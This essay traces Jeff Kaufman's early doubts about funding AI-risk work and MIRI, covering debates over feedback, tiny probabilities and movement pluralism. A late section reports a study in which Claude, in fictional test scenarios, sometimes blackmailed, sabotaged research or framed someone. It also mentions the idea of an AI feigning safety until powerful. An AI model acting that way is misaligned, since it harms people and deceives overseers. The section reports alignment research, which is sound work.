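# Jeff Kaufman's doubts about AI risk and MIRI before 2017

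## Kaufman, MIRI and his posts from 2010 to 2014

Jeff Kaufman is a programmer in Boston who has given away a large share of his income since 2009 and explains his reasons on a public blog. Before 2017 he thought the people who put the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) ahead of every other charitable cause were probably wrong. He also doubted that money given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI much smarter than humans, did much good. In June 2017 he set out to study the question properly. The evidence of his earlier views consists of a few blog posts, one conference talk and scattered comments, and there is very little for the years up to 2014.

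In *My Effective Altruism Timeline* (2013), Kaufman recalls reading "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" at the end of 2008. The 1972 essay, by the philosopher Peter Singer, argues that people in rich countries have a duty to give the world's poor far more than they do, and this argument led Kaufman to start giving. Long discussions with Julia Wise, now his wife, had already made him receptive to it. He made his first donation, to Oxfam, in April 2009. At that stage he gave little thought to results and assumed that a good organisation would set its own priorities well.

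Two months later Wise wrote to him about GiveWell, a new organisation that ranked charities by the evidence for their work. He was only partly persuaded. He replied that cost per life saved was a good measure, but only for direct interventions such as vaccination, because it was much too hard to calculate for education or agricultural research. By the beginning of 2012 he was nonetheless giving to GiveWell's top charity. The worry in his email is relevant to what he later wrote about AI, since donors who insist on measured results tend to pass over work whose results come late or are hard to measure. In 2010 he also spoke with Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, who was trying to build a community of people with similar interests. Kaufman found the idea strange at the time, and his account of the contact does not mention AI.

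The community soon existed anyway, under the name effective altruism (EA). Its members try to find out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In *When Did EA Start?*, Kaufman (2023) places its formation between 2008 and 2012. Some members practise earning to give, which means taking well-paid work to donate a large part of the pay. Kaufman joined Google in 2012 for that purpose, according to *Jeff Kaufman*, a profile by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. He and Wise have donated more than $2 million.

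Kaufman donated mainly to fight poverty and disease. Other effective altruists gave more weight to people not yet born. According to GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), a popular idea in the movement is that most of the people donors can help will live in the future. Some who hold this view conclude that an altruist's most important goal is to reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or, in the broader usage, permanently ruins its future. MIRI appealed to donors who reasoned this way.

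### MIRI's appeal to donors

Until 2013 MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), or the Singularity Institute for short. Its argument starts with the forecast that programmers will at some point build an AI that is better than people at designing AI. That AI can design a better one, which can do the same, eventually producing a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nothing in this process makes the system's goals good for people. A superintelligence would pursue whatever goals its design gave it, and if those goals left out human welfare, people would be unable to correct it.

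The institute's remedy was "Friendly AI", a design whose goals are good and stay good. Its researchers treated this as a mathematical problem and wanted to start early, because the theory had to be ready before anyone built the machine. The last part of the case was that few people worked on the problem or funded it, so a modest donation could have a large effect. MIRI (2015) later described the benefits as well as the danger, saying that an AI that people did control could automate science and so help solve humanity's largest problems sooner.

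A donor could accept the forecast and the danger and still decline to give, because the case for giving also depends on the claim that MIRI's mathematics will make a difference. MIRI's *Effective Altruism and Flow Through Effects* (2013) states that its work is meant to do good indirectly, by influencing the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the general range of human intellectual abilities.

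The appeals sought small sums. The Singularity Institute's summer appeal of 2011, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, promised, among other things, a list of open problems in Friendly AI for other researchers to work on. In winter 2012, supporters offered to match donations up to $115,000, for a possible total of $230,000. The Singularity Institute (2012) told donors that it had spent twelve years largely on movement building, through conferences and the discussion site LessWrong, and would now turn to research. It cited more than thirty research papers and a week-long workshop on one open problem, whose participants judged their progress to be worth one to three papers. It also hoped to recruit a team of first-rate mathematicians. By the following summer, MIRI (2013) had raised the matching offer to $200,000 and reported six major new papers. That winter, the investor Peter Thiel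 matched all gifts, and MIRI (2013) announced that he would add three dollars for every dollar from new large donors.

Donors gave for reasons that had little to do with measured results. The donor in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) had looked at the institute's papers, but mostly as a check after discussions on LessWrong had already convinced him or her. The institute's leaders could not offer donors much help in comparing charities. During the 2012 appeal, a reader asked whether to give to the institute or to the Center for Applied Rationality, a new group that had grown out of the institute and taught reasoning skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, leaned towards the newer group but wrote that flipping a coin came close to his own view. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, thought the world too uncertain to tell which gift would do more good, and told supporters to back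 whichever group excited them more. Such answers would not have helped a donor compare the institute with a vaccination charity.

### Objections from other donors

GiveWell's followers kept asking what it thought of the institute, and co-founder Holden Karnofsky answered briefly in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits that deserved serious discussion, but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. In the comments, he explained that he had heard many proposals for reducing existential risk directly, but none convinced him that it would help humanity survive more than everyday good works, which also add to the resources and skills that people can draw on. It bothered him that the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people asking for money. Projects with some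 tangible result in the short or medium term were more open to reality checks and, he thought, more likely to succeed.

Karnofsky likened such giving to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Nick Beckstead, later a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered with the example of voting. In some swing states one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, but nobody calls voting there a Pascal's mugging. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive. An effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that would lower the risk by one in a billion and save about seven lives in expectation. Beckstead believed that a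 lifetime of effective donations could do as much. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because millions of other people also vote but few donate to prevent extinction.

Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no figure for the institute's chance of success and could not set a lower bound on it. Beckstead thought lower bounds were easier to set. People who cannot say how likely the copper market is to boom in thirty years, he argued, can still say that the odds are at least 1 in 1,000. His argument works better for the risk from AI than for the charity's effect on that risk. Someone may be sure that AI poses at least a 1 in 1,000 risk and have no idea whether a particular small institute lowers it. Another commenter, Ian Turner, raised the possibility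 that a charity of this kind might cause the disaster it meant to prevent.

In 2012 Karnofsky published a longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He criticised the institute's competence, its reasoning and its treatment of "tool" AI, meaning a system that works out answers for people to use and does not act on goals of its own. Muehlhauser replied that the objections were either correct, especially on past competence, or wrong but not yet answered by the institute "in clear argumentative writing". He added that comprehensive changes were under way. Karnofsky counted this frankness in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser had also conceded a lot to donors, who could judge the institute's case only by what it had written.

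In 2013 Peter Hurford, another donor in the movement, extended the complaint to every cause without a track record. He agreed that the far future matters most but denied that anyone knew how to influence it reliably. His evidence came from charities with measurable results. GiveWell had found errors in a published estimate for deworming, and correcting them raised the cost of a year of healthy life from $3.41 to $326.43. VillageReach, once GiveWell's top charity at under $1,000 per life saved, had looked worse with each review until GiveWell was unsure whether it had any effect. Hurford argued that if these estimates could be so wrong, nobody should trust looser ones about MIRI. He compared giving to such causes to paying $2 for a chance at $100 without knowing the odds. He wanted donors to first fund projects that would teach them more about what works, and to give to proven charities when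 no such project was available.

Defenders of AI risk work conceded part of this. The most careful of them gave the whole effort against AI risk a small-to-medium chance of making an enormous difference to the future, and MIRI a far smaller share of that chance, because the institute was tiny and its approach might prove irrelevant. On learning, MIRI's leadership answered that hard mathematics attracted very able people, some of whom then turned to questions of strategy, and that attempting the problem was a way to discover how hard it was. This partly answers Hurford, though a donor would still have had to rely on MIRI to report what it had learned.

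### What Kaufman wrote

Kaufman published about 130 posts on giving between 2009 and the end of 2014. None has AI or MIRI in its title, and the first post he filed under AI risk dates from June 2017. His clearest remark on MIRI in those years is one sentence in *Future People and Giving*, posted on 7 October 2011, seven months before Karnofsky's long critique.

Someone had asked him that week whether he valued the happiness of future people or only of those alive now, and he was surprised that anyone found the question hard. He saw no difference between helping a stranger far away and helping one who will be born in ten years. He preferred to help people now for practical reasons: helping future people is riskier, it is harder to tell whether the help is working, and people who receive help today can go on to help others. He was willing to make exceptions. If an asteroid had a 90 per cent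 chance of hitting the earth within a decade, he would spend money on helping a few people survive to rebuild humanity, even if each dollar produced little happiness.

He then turned to existential risk and the difficulty of evaluating charities. A vaccination charity can compare the people it serves with a control group and measure vaccinations, cases of disease, school dropouts or income. He could think of no metric for a charity that claims to limit the risk of nanotechnology. He wrote that most charities fail even with the best intentions, because doing good work is very hard "without the feedback of the market". This made him "skeptical of charities like the SIAI", which were trying to reduce a very unpredictable future risk. He thought an effective charity in this field might well do more good per dollar than VillageReach, but he was not sure one existed.

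Kaufman questioned whether a charity working on a real risk would reduce it, as Karnofsky had the year before. Kaufman had been on GiveWell's mailing list since December 2010 and may have got the idea there, but he credited nobody. He left most of MIRI's argument unaddressed and took no position on whether superintelligence was likely or dangerous. He listed nuclear war, asteroids, nanotechnology, climate change, epidemics and biological warfare "among others" as things that could end humanity, and did not name AI, though he named the institute two paragraphs later. His asteroid example shows that he would have donated without a metric if a disaster were nearly certain and the way to help were obvious.

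He certainly knew Karnofsky's position in detail two years later. On 19 August 2013 Karnofsky and Beckstead discussed the long-run effects of charity by telephone with Carl Shulman of MIRI, Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, and Robert Wiblin of Giving What We Can. Kaufman transcribed the recording and published it as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). He was not on the call and added no opinion to the transcript. Karnofsky feared that research into effects a thousand years away would produce rough calculations that he would never trust enough to drop a promising cause. Wiblin wanted somebody to try such research in public, though he thought it would probably yield few concrete recommendations.

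Kaufman's other early writing related to AI risk is about whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain in enough detail that a computer can run it as a program. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a LessWrong post of October 2011, he noted that the economist Robin Hanson considered this the most likely route to AI. Kaufman looked for a small nervous system that researchers might already have emulated. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. He found three attempts to simulate the whole animal, all incomplete. The Hiroshima group did not know the strengths of the connections, so it used a learning algorithm to find values that worked.

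A few days later, in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), he roughly estimated how long emulating a human brain would take. Researchers had spent at least 15 years on the worm and might need ten more. He guessed that the worm required a hundredth of the discovery and innovation that a human brain would, which gives 100 × 25 = 2,500 years. Early successes would attract more researchers and might speed the work up tenfold, reducing the total to 250 years. He acknowledged "huge uncertainties" but did not expect anyone to upload a person this century. The result depends almost entirely on the two guessed multipliers. When a LessWrong reader objected that he had no good evidence for the first, Kaufman replied that worms are easier than people because they are transparent, thin and learn little, but agreed that this was not strong evidence.

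He was also worried about computing power. Simulating a human brain at the level of its electrical activity would take machines about a million times faster than the best of 2011. Reaching that speed would require computing power to double every eighteen months for thirty years, and he doubted that the doubling would last. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) he reported little change in the worm research and a slowdown in chip improvement that made the prospects "substantially worse". These doubts did little to weaken MIRI's forecast, which was about AI that programmers design and did not depend on anyone copying a brain.

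Kaufman was right to be cautious about simulating the worm. David Dalrymple, who was working on the problem at MIT, had told him in 2011 to expect a result in two or three years, and put the probability of a complete simulation by 2020 at 99.8 per cent. Dalrymple abandoned the project in 2012, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) still describes the simulation as an open problem. Kaufman's own guess of about ten years was also too short.

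## The 2015 talk on global poverty and its argument about AI risk

Kaufman gave his fullest early account of AI risk in a talk at EA Global 2015, a conference of the effective altruism movement. The organisers had asked him at short notice to fill in for another speaker and explain why effective altruists should put global poverty first. He expected to be on a panel, but about two hours beforehand he found out that he had to give a talk, so he skipped lunch to write it. On 11 August Kaufman (2015) posted a text version, *Why Global Poverty?*, which he thought was probably closer to his views than what he had said aloud but "still not as well grounded as I'd like".

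### The case for poverty charities

His case compared what rich countries would pay to save lives with what it cost in poor ones. Britain's National Health Service would pay for a new procedure if a year of healthy life cost less than about $50,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency would require pollution controls costing up to $9.1 million for each life saved, and other American agencies had similar limits. Poor countries could not afford far cheaper measures. GiveWell estimated at the time that bednets, which protect sleepers from malaria, saved a life for about $2,300, and that treating children for intestinal worms added a healthy year for about $75. On these figures, a dollar spent on bednets saved about 4,000 times as many lives as a dollar spent at the $9.1 million limit.

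None of these numbers is exact. Dividing $9 million per life by $50,000 per year implies a lifespan of 180 years, and Kaufman admitted he could not explain the discrepancy. He also called GiveWell's figures very rough. But the gap between rich and poor countries would remain even with a hundredfold error, slightly larger than the one Hurford had cited for deworming. At $7,500 per healthy year, the treatment would still cost less than a sixth of the British limit.

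Kaufman then compared poverty with existential risk, animal suffering and movement building. He thought animal charities could also learn from their results, but he valued people much more than animals. Movement building had weaker feedback, because it is hard to tell what made someone join, but he thought there was enough to make progress. He tried to split his own efforts equally between movement building and helping people directly, and he chose poverty for the direct half. He was therefore willing to back work whose results nobody could measure well, but he objected to AI risk work because he saw no usable feedback in it at all.

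### The feedback argument

Kaufman placed existential risks on a spectrum. At one end he put dangers such as asteroids, which scientists understand fairly well and governments already pay to track, so another donation adds little. At the other end he put an AI "that destroys us through its indifference". Few people worked on that risk, they had little money, and nobody understood the problem well. Kaufman accepted that neglect usually suggests a contribution will go far, but he wanted to know how anyone could tell whether they were making progress.

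Kaufman argued that people succeed when they have good feedback loops and otherwise tend to go in random directions. A shopper who buys something useless can complain or go to another shop. Someone who receives a useless gift has fewer options, and someone whose gift never arrives may not know that it was sent. Charity has this problem because donors buy things for other people. Donors can reduce it by involving recipients in decisions, giving them cash to spend as they like, or running experiments to see which kinds of help work.

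Kaufman did not know how to do anything similar for AI risk. Researchers can theorise that an AI needs certain properties if it is not to kill everyone, work out which theorems would help its designers give it those properties, and try to prove them. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but not whether these are the theorems designers will need. The researchers might prove everything they set out to prove and win the respect of mathematicians while working on the wrong problem, and Kaufman said that in that case "Everything will still seem like it's going well."

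In 2011 he had said that he could think of no metric for such charities. He now went further and argued that a donor could learn little even from success by the researchers' own standards. He called extinction "clearly really bad" and did not argue that the risk was unreal or unimportant. He gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, and he did not claim that superintelligence was far off or that anyone had picked the wrong theorems. He also allowed that there might be a "sweet spot" between asteroids and AI, where donors could make progress on risks that governments overlooked because future generations cannot vote. He knew of no good candidates and asked the audience to suggest some. He said the question was not settled, but for the time being he recommended GiveWell's top charities.

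### A worked comparison

Kaufman did not calculate how much AI research would have to achieve to compete with bednets. The following sum is an illustration and not his own. At $2,300 per life, $1 million spent on bednets saves about 435 people. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so $1 million spent on AI research would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by

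435 ÷ 7,300,000,000 ≈ 0.00000006,

or about 6 in 100 million. If the risk had been 10 per cent, it would have to fall to 9.999994 per cent.

Kaufman objects that no observation could distinguish so small a reduction from zero, though an enthusiast might find it easy to believe in. Bednet donors cannot point to the 435 people they saved either, but researchers can compare deaths in many villages with nets and many without. They cannot make a similar comparison for extinction because there is only one world to observe. Donors must therefore rely on indirect signs, such as proofs and the opinion of other mathematicians. By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If mathematicians would admire the theorems equally whether or not they made AI safer, their admiration leaves a donor as unsure as before. Kaufman's argument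 still holds if admiration is slightly more likely for useful theorems, as long as the difference is too small to guide a donation.

Counting future people makes the required reduction much smaller. If extinction would also prevent 7.3 trillion future lives, a thousand times the population of 2015, the research would match bednets by lowering the risk by 6 in 100 billion. A donor could reach that figure by assuming that the mathematics had a 1 per cent chance of being relevant and that, if it was, $1 million would lower the risk by 6 in a billion. Kaufman valued future people as much as present ones and did not object to this step in principle. But a larger future only multiplies whatever effect the research has, so an effect of zero stays zero and any harm also grows a thousandfold. Both of the donor's figures are guesses that no later result would correct, much as Karnofsky had complained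 to Beckstead in 2010.

### Gram_Stone's reply

In February 2016, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, Gram_Stone, replied to Kaufman in *On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*. The reply centred on the point that a donor may still have to act on guesses. Gram_Stone agreed with Kaufman about asteroids, and agreed that nobody can try an intervention against extinction, watch the result and try again, but argued that people can sometimes reason their way to a justified belief about what will work without seeing the outcome. For example, Gram_Stone thought there were convincing reasons to study the mathematics of self-reference before tackling the larger problem of AI risk.

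One of the reply's three examples was that the founders of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets, had to choose nets before they had seen their own programme work. This is weak support, because others had already tested nets and found that they prevented malaria, whereas AI researchers had no earlier superintelligence to learn from.

Gram_Stone next imagined donors whom a dictatorship keeps underground, free to give money but never allowed to learn what it achieved. These donors would still choose where to give, using their best guess. That seems right, but Kaufman's audience could see results for one of its options, and so could stop funding it if it failed. That is a reason to prefer that option even when a donor's best guess is that the two are equally good.

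In the last example, a driver on a remote road sees a man with a flat tyre and, further on, someone lying motionless. The driver knows how to change a tyre but has no medical training. Gram_Stone would still go to the person on the ground, because a life matters so much more than a tyre. The example shows that a reliable remedy for a small problem need not take priority over an uncertain attempt at a large one. However, the driver who walks over will see at once whether the person is breathing, and Gram_Stone mentions that he might be fine, whereas Kaufman was worried about helpers who never get such direct evidence about the problem.

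The example better supports Gram_Stone's other conclusion, that Kaufman's own premises lead to research on existential risk strategy. If people do not know how to reduce existential risk, they can pay someone to find out, and since a solution would do far more good than any poverty charity, the research could be worth a lot. Such research also has a feedback problem, because a strategy paper can be mistaken, just as a theorem can be irrelevant. But it might identify projects whose results people can observe, which would meet Kaufman's objection by his own standard.

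Gram_Stone later suggested that some donors avoid these causes out of ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds even when the two are equally good under standard decision theory. Comparing causes side by side might strengthen this tendency. This may explain some donors' reluctance, but Kaufman had a further reason, that donors without feedback cannot correct their mistakes.

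### Kaufman's reassessment in 2022

Kaufman came to agree with much of this. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, posted on 1 June 2022, he was unhappy with how he had treated existential risk and called the passage about the sweet spot "mostly wrong". He used a distinction from Owen Cotton-Barratt, another writer on effective altruism, between "Phase 1" work, which does good indirectly by exploring options or building capacity, and "Phase 2" work, which improves the world more concretely. Phase 2 work includes distributing bednets, detecting disease outbreaks and stopping people from illicitly making dangerous DNA.

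In 2015 he had looked for Phase 2 projects to reduce existential risk, found none, and settled on poverty. He now thought he should have seen that searching for such projects was a strong candidate for Phase 1 work. The search would probably have led to projects that were more important, tractable and neglected than the best ones in global poverty. Others had since done that search, and he could point to a list of concrete projects in biosecurity alone. This is close to the conclusion of Gram_Stone's reply, which Kaufman did not mention.

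He had also lost much of his confidence that governments were adequately addressing the well-understood risks. One reason was the theoretical point that preventing a catastrophe also benefits people in other countries, who do not pay for it. The other was watching governments respond to a pandemic. When Kaufman shared the post on LessWrong, two readers disagreed about his asteroid example. One thought many dangerous objects were still unidentified and nobody had a proven way to deflect them. The other cited a spacecraft then on its way to hit an asteroid as a test, and considered asteroid defense well funded compared with work on other existential risks.

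Kaufman did not withdraw the feedback argument. He wrote that it had been "primarily criticism of MIRI's approach", and that he later liked the emphasis on empirical feedback he heard from someone who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper. That reading is narrower than the original, because in the talk he never named MIRI and presented the lack of feedback as a problem with AI risk in general. He also still thought that the movement could put too much into Phase 1 work. He did not tell donors to move their money from poverty to existential risk, because the good projects he knew of were short of people rather than funds. His advice did change for people leaving earning to give for direct work. He now thought they would probably do more good working on existential risk if the job suited them.

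### What became of MIRI's research

The theoretical work Kaufman had in mind was then MIRI's main activity. In a history of its strategy, MIRI (2024) says it began focusing in 2013 on "Agent Foundations", the study of basic questions about how an intelligent agent reasons and acts. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on new projects that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the part of this work he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He had hoped to find a new basis for building AI that people could align with human purposes, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. He did not know whether his team had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed.

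Kaufman had said that things would seem to be going well, but in this project they had not. Researchers can easily notice slow progress, though. Kaufman was worried about research that succeeds but turns out to be irrelevant, and this project never got far enough to test that. Soares's uncertainty about why the project failed fits Kaufman's argument better, since the failure did not show whether the theory had been wrong.

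In 2023 MIRI prioritized policy and public communication over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should do more empirical work.

MIRI (2025) told donors in its next fundraiser that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, which leaves out its years of movement building before 2013. Its largest recent project was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, though it still supported a small amount of technical research. It sought $6 million and reported raising just over $1.8 million and securing all the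 matching funds on offer. MIRI has continued its advocacy, and in October 2026 it updated a memo that collects Chinese statements on AI governance.

When MIRI posted the appeal on the EA Forum, a reader asked which of its projects had succeeded and how it knew. An employee, speaking personally, called Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee also thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing. Ten years earlier, Kaufman had argued that respect from other researchers could not show whether the mathematics was useful. The employee's answer is good evidence that the ideas spread, but it doesn't show whether they made any AI safer.

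### Whether experiments supply the feedback

Researchers can now test safety methods on working AI systems, which was hardly possible when Kaufman gave his talk. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fault in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In fictional scenarios that gave Claude a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the version they studied, did so in 22 per cent of trials.

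The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar scenarios, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers also ran separate automated audits, which look for bad behaviour in a wider range of situations, and found that training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour there. They warned that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

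The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the training text, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

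This is a feedback loop. The researchers had an idea that seemed to work, a separate measurement showed that it had not worked well enough, and they replaced it. Kaufman said in 2015 that nobody knew how to build such a loop for AI risk, and for the behaviour of existing models that is no longer true. The study also gives an example of the error he feared, because the team would have thought everything was going well if it had relied on the original test. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, adds that a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

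Kutasov and colleagues write that their audits may miss situations in which Claude would take harmful action, and that their methods may work less well on more capable models. In 2016 Gram_Stone, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had raised the harder problem that a sufficiently intelligent unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Such a system would pass the audits as easily as a safe one, so researchers could learn no more from its good results than Kaufman could have learned from admiration for a theorem.

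## Defending AI-risk donors while disagreeing with them, 2015 and 2016

Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, attended the 2015 conference where Kaufman made the case for global poverty, and wrote about it in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He credited effective altruism with saving lives and taking the suffering of farm animals seriously, but worried that a movement that began by fighting poverty was turning into one that paid for computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews partly blamed the membership, which was very white, very male and full of technology workers. He suggested that computer science majors had convinced each other that computer science research was the best way to save the world.

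Matthews also objected to the arithmetic. In a passage quoted by the blogger Matt Ball in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), he says people usually told him that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk beats poverty relief, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Matthews replied that this logic could defend almost anything. If $1,000 given to MIRI lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, but if it lowers the chance by only about 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves a ten-trillionth of a life. Matthews did not believe that anyone could tell which figure was right.

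Scott Alexander, a blogger in the movement, answered him in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a post on Slate Star Codex. He imagined that a presidential election ends in a tie and a researcher wins the lottery twice. Just afterwards, as the researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI, a tornado snatches him up, a meteorite hits him and a terrorist bomb kills him. Alexander put the odds of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who uses a number that small for MIRI is therefore saying that a donation is about as likely to help as all these events are to happen together.

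Alexander was right that a donor cannot pick such numbers freely. At Kaufman's price of $2,300 per life, $1,000 spent on bednets saves about 0.43 lives. With 10⁵² future lives at stake, giving the same $1,000 to MIRI would save more lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by more than about 4 × 10⁻⁵³. But this assumes that the donation lowers the risk at all, and Kaufman doubted that anyone could check this. Alexander added that people worried about AI seldom used the argument from tiny probabilities and did not depend on it. He gave less than a third of his own donations to charities concerned with existential risk, and respected people who gave less.

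### Kaufman's case for a broad movement

Kaufman agreed with Matthews that poverty should come first, but he did not want the movement to disown people who disagreed. He made his case in two posts that August, without mentioning Matthews in either.

The first, *Dismissing Causes* (2015), is about how altruists should argue. Kaufman writes that donors should be glad to be shown that another charity does more good for the same money, even if it works on a different problem. Someone who pays for wells should consider switching to bednets, unless they value wells for their own sake. Comparisons within a single cause are easier, but a donor who looked only at malaria charities would never have considered smallpox eradication, one of the best things people have ever done.

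Comparing causes raises questions on which there is no consensus. Kaufman's examples include how much animals matter, how to weigh saving lives against reducing suffering, and whether to work on something that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. He thought that when people with the same information reach different conclusions, the disagreement can expose a mistake in someone's reasoning or show them what they value. He recommended telling the other person what one would have expected them to support and asking "what am I missing?" rather than asking why they were wasting their time. He concluded that the movement had to be a "broad tent" because knowledge of how to improve the world was still "early and incomplete".

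In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (16 August 2015), he applied this to AI. He imagined an outsider who sees effective altruists trying to prevent "death-by-evil-robots" and concludes that the movement wastes money that could have bought bednets. The outsider warns people to stay away and wants the movement to distance itself from the "loonies". Kaufman replied that such warnings did no good, even if AI-risk research really was a waste of money.

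Kaufman thought AI-risk advocates were wrong, but not "clearly and obviously with no room for discussion". He believed they had thought carefully and sincerely about how to help people the most, and had answered some difficult questions differently than he did. He named three such questions but did not work through them or give his own answers.

### The three questions

The case for working on AI risk depends partly on whether bringing additional people into existence matters morally. Kaufman's equal concern for future people does not settle this, because someone can care about everyone who will ever live and still see no loss in a life that never begins. Extinction would kill everyone alive, but most of the lives in Bostrom's figure are ones it would prevent from starting. The case is much weaker for a donor who does not count those lives. Such a donor still has billions of deaths to prevent,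 but needs to believe that the research makes a much larger difference to the risk.

Ryan Carey, who also replied to Matthews, thought the argument did not require counting future people equally. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk* (2015), he pointed out that if each of the next dozen generations mattered only a tenth as much as the present one, together they would matter 1.2 times as much. This will not persuade a donor who sees no loss in preventing a life, because that donor gives those generations no weight.

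Kaufman also asked how well people can make progress without good feedback loops, the subject of his talk. Donors who think careful reasoning can identify useful theorems long before anyone applies them have a reason to fund MIRI, while those who expect such research to go off course will prefer bednets, or AI work with results people can check. This question bears more directly on MIRI than the first, because counting future people strengthens the case for preventing any cause of extinction, including asteroids and pandemics.

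The last question was what route scientific progress in AI would take. Kaufman did not list the possibilities, but several would matter to a donor. If programmers soon built a superintelligence from principles that mathematicians could analyse beforehand, MIRI's early start would be valuable. If AI improved gradually, researchers could study the dangers in weaker systems first. And if it came from machine learning, in which a system learns from data and nobody specifies its reasoning in detail, theorems about ideal agents might not apply to it.

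Carey reported that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050, which Carey thought was soon enough to worry about. An early date makes safety work more urgent, but a donor can't use it to decide which work to fund. Machine learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, which weakens the case for the mathematics MIRI favoured in 2015 but not the case for worrying about AI.

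### Whether AI risk took money from the poor

Kaufman had another argument for people who considered AI-risk research worthless. He thought that if its donors had never heard of effective altruism, they would probably have spent the money on themselves, as most people do. He conceded that some people had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but he thought, without offering figures, that people who joined the movement and gave much more to poverty charities far outweighed them.

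Someone who cares only about poverty needs only part of the argument. If the movement leads some donors to move $1 million from Oxfam to MIRI, and leads others to spend $5 million on bednets instead of on themselves, poverty charities gain a net $4 million, however much new money MIRI also receives.

The sums involved at the time support Kaufman's argument. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI had an annual budget of about $1 million. GiveWell reports that it moved $28.2 million to its recommended charities in 2014, including money from the foundation Good Ventures. Even if MIRI's whole budget had come from poverty charities, those charities would have gained overall as long as more than about 4 per cent of the money GiveWell moved was new to them. Among other groups working on AI risk, the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of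 similar size, and the Future of Life Institute had received $10 million from Elon Musk for research grants. But Kaufman's argument was about donors who would otherwise have helped the poor, and there is no sign that Musk would otherwise have given the money to a poverty charity.

The movement's own surveys are less decisive. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues analysed answers from 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists. Of these, 211 had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, which had the fourth-largest number of donors. When asked which causes they supported, 579 chose poverty and 332 chose AI risk, and many chose both. These counts are a poor guide to how much money each cause received. The respondents gave $5.23 million in 2013, but one person gave $2 million of it, and the median was $450. Even the donor counts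 are doubtful. The survey lists 764 donor-charity pairs but reports that only 213 people gave to any charity and that 95 of them gave to more than one, figures that conflict unless they cover different groups.

A year later, .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* covered 2,352 members, who had given $6.77 million in 2014. Poverty was the top priority for 37 per cent. Research into which causes deserve priority came second with 9.4 per cent, so AI risk had no more than that. Most members had not made AI their first cause, though Matthews may still have been right about the direction of change or about the most vocal people at the conference.

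Some evidence fits Kaufman's belief that people give more after joining. .impact could compare two years of giving for only 56 donors, whose median increase was $296. Cundy (2016), in the full report on the 2015 survey, found that the median gift in 2014 was $330 overall but $1,500 among people involved since 2013 or earlier. But longer-standing members may also have been older and richer. In *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, Gwern allowed for age and income in a separate survey of LessWrong readers and still found that effective altruists gave more. This does not show that the movement made them generous, since generous people may be more likely to join it.

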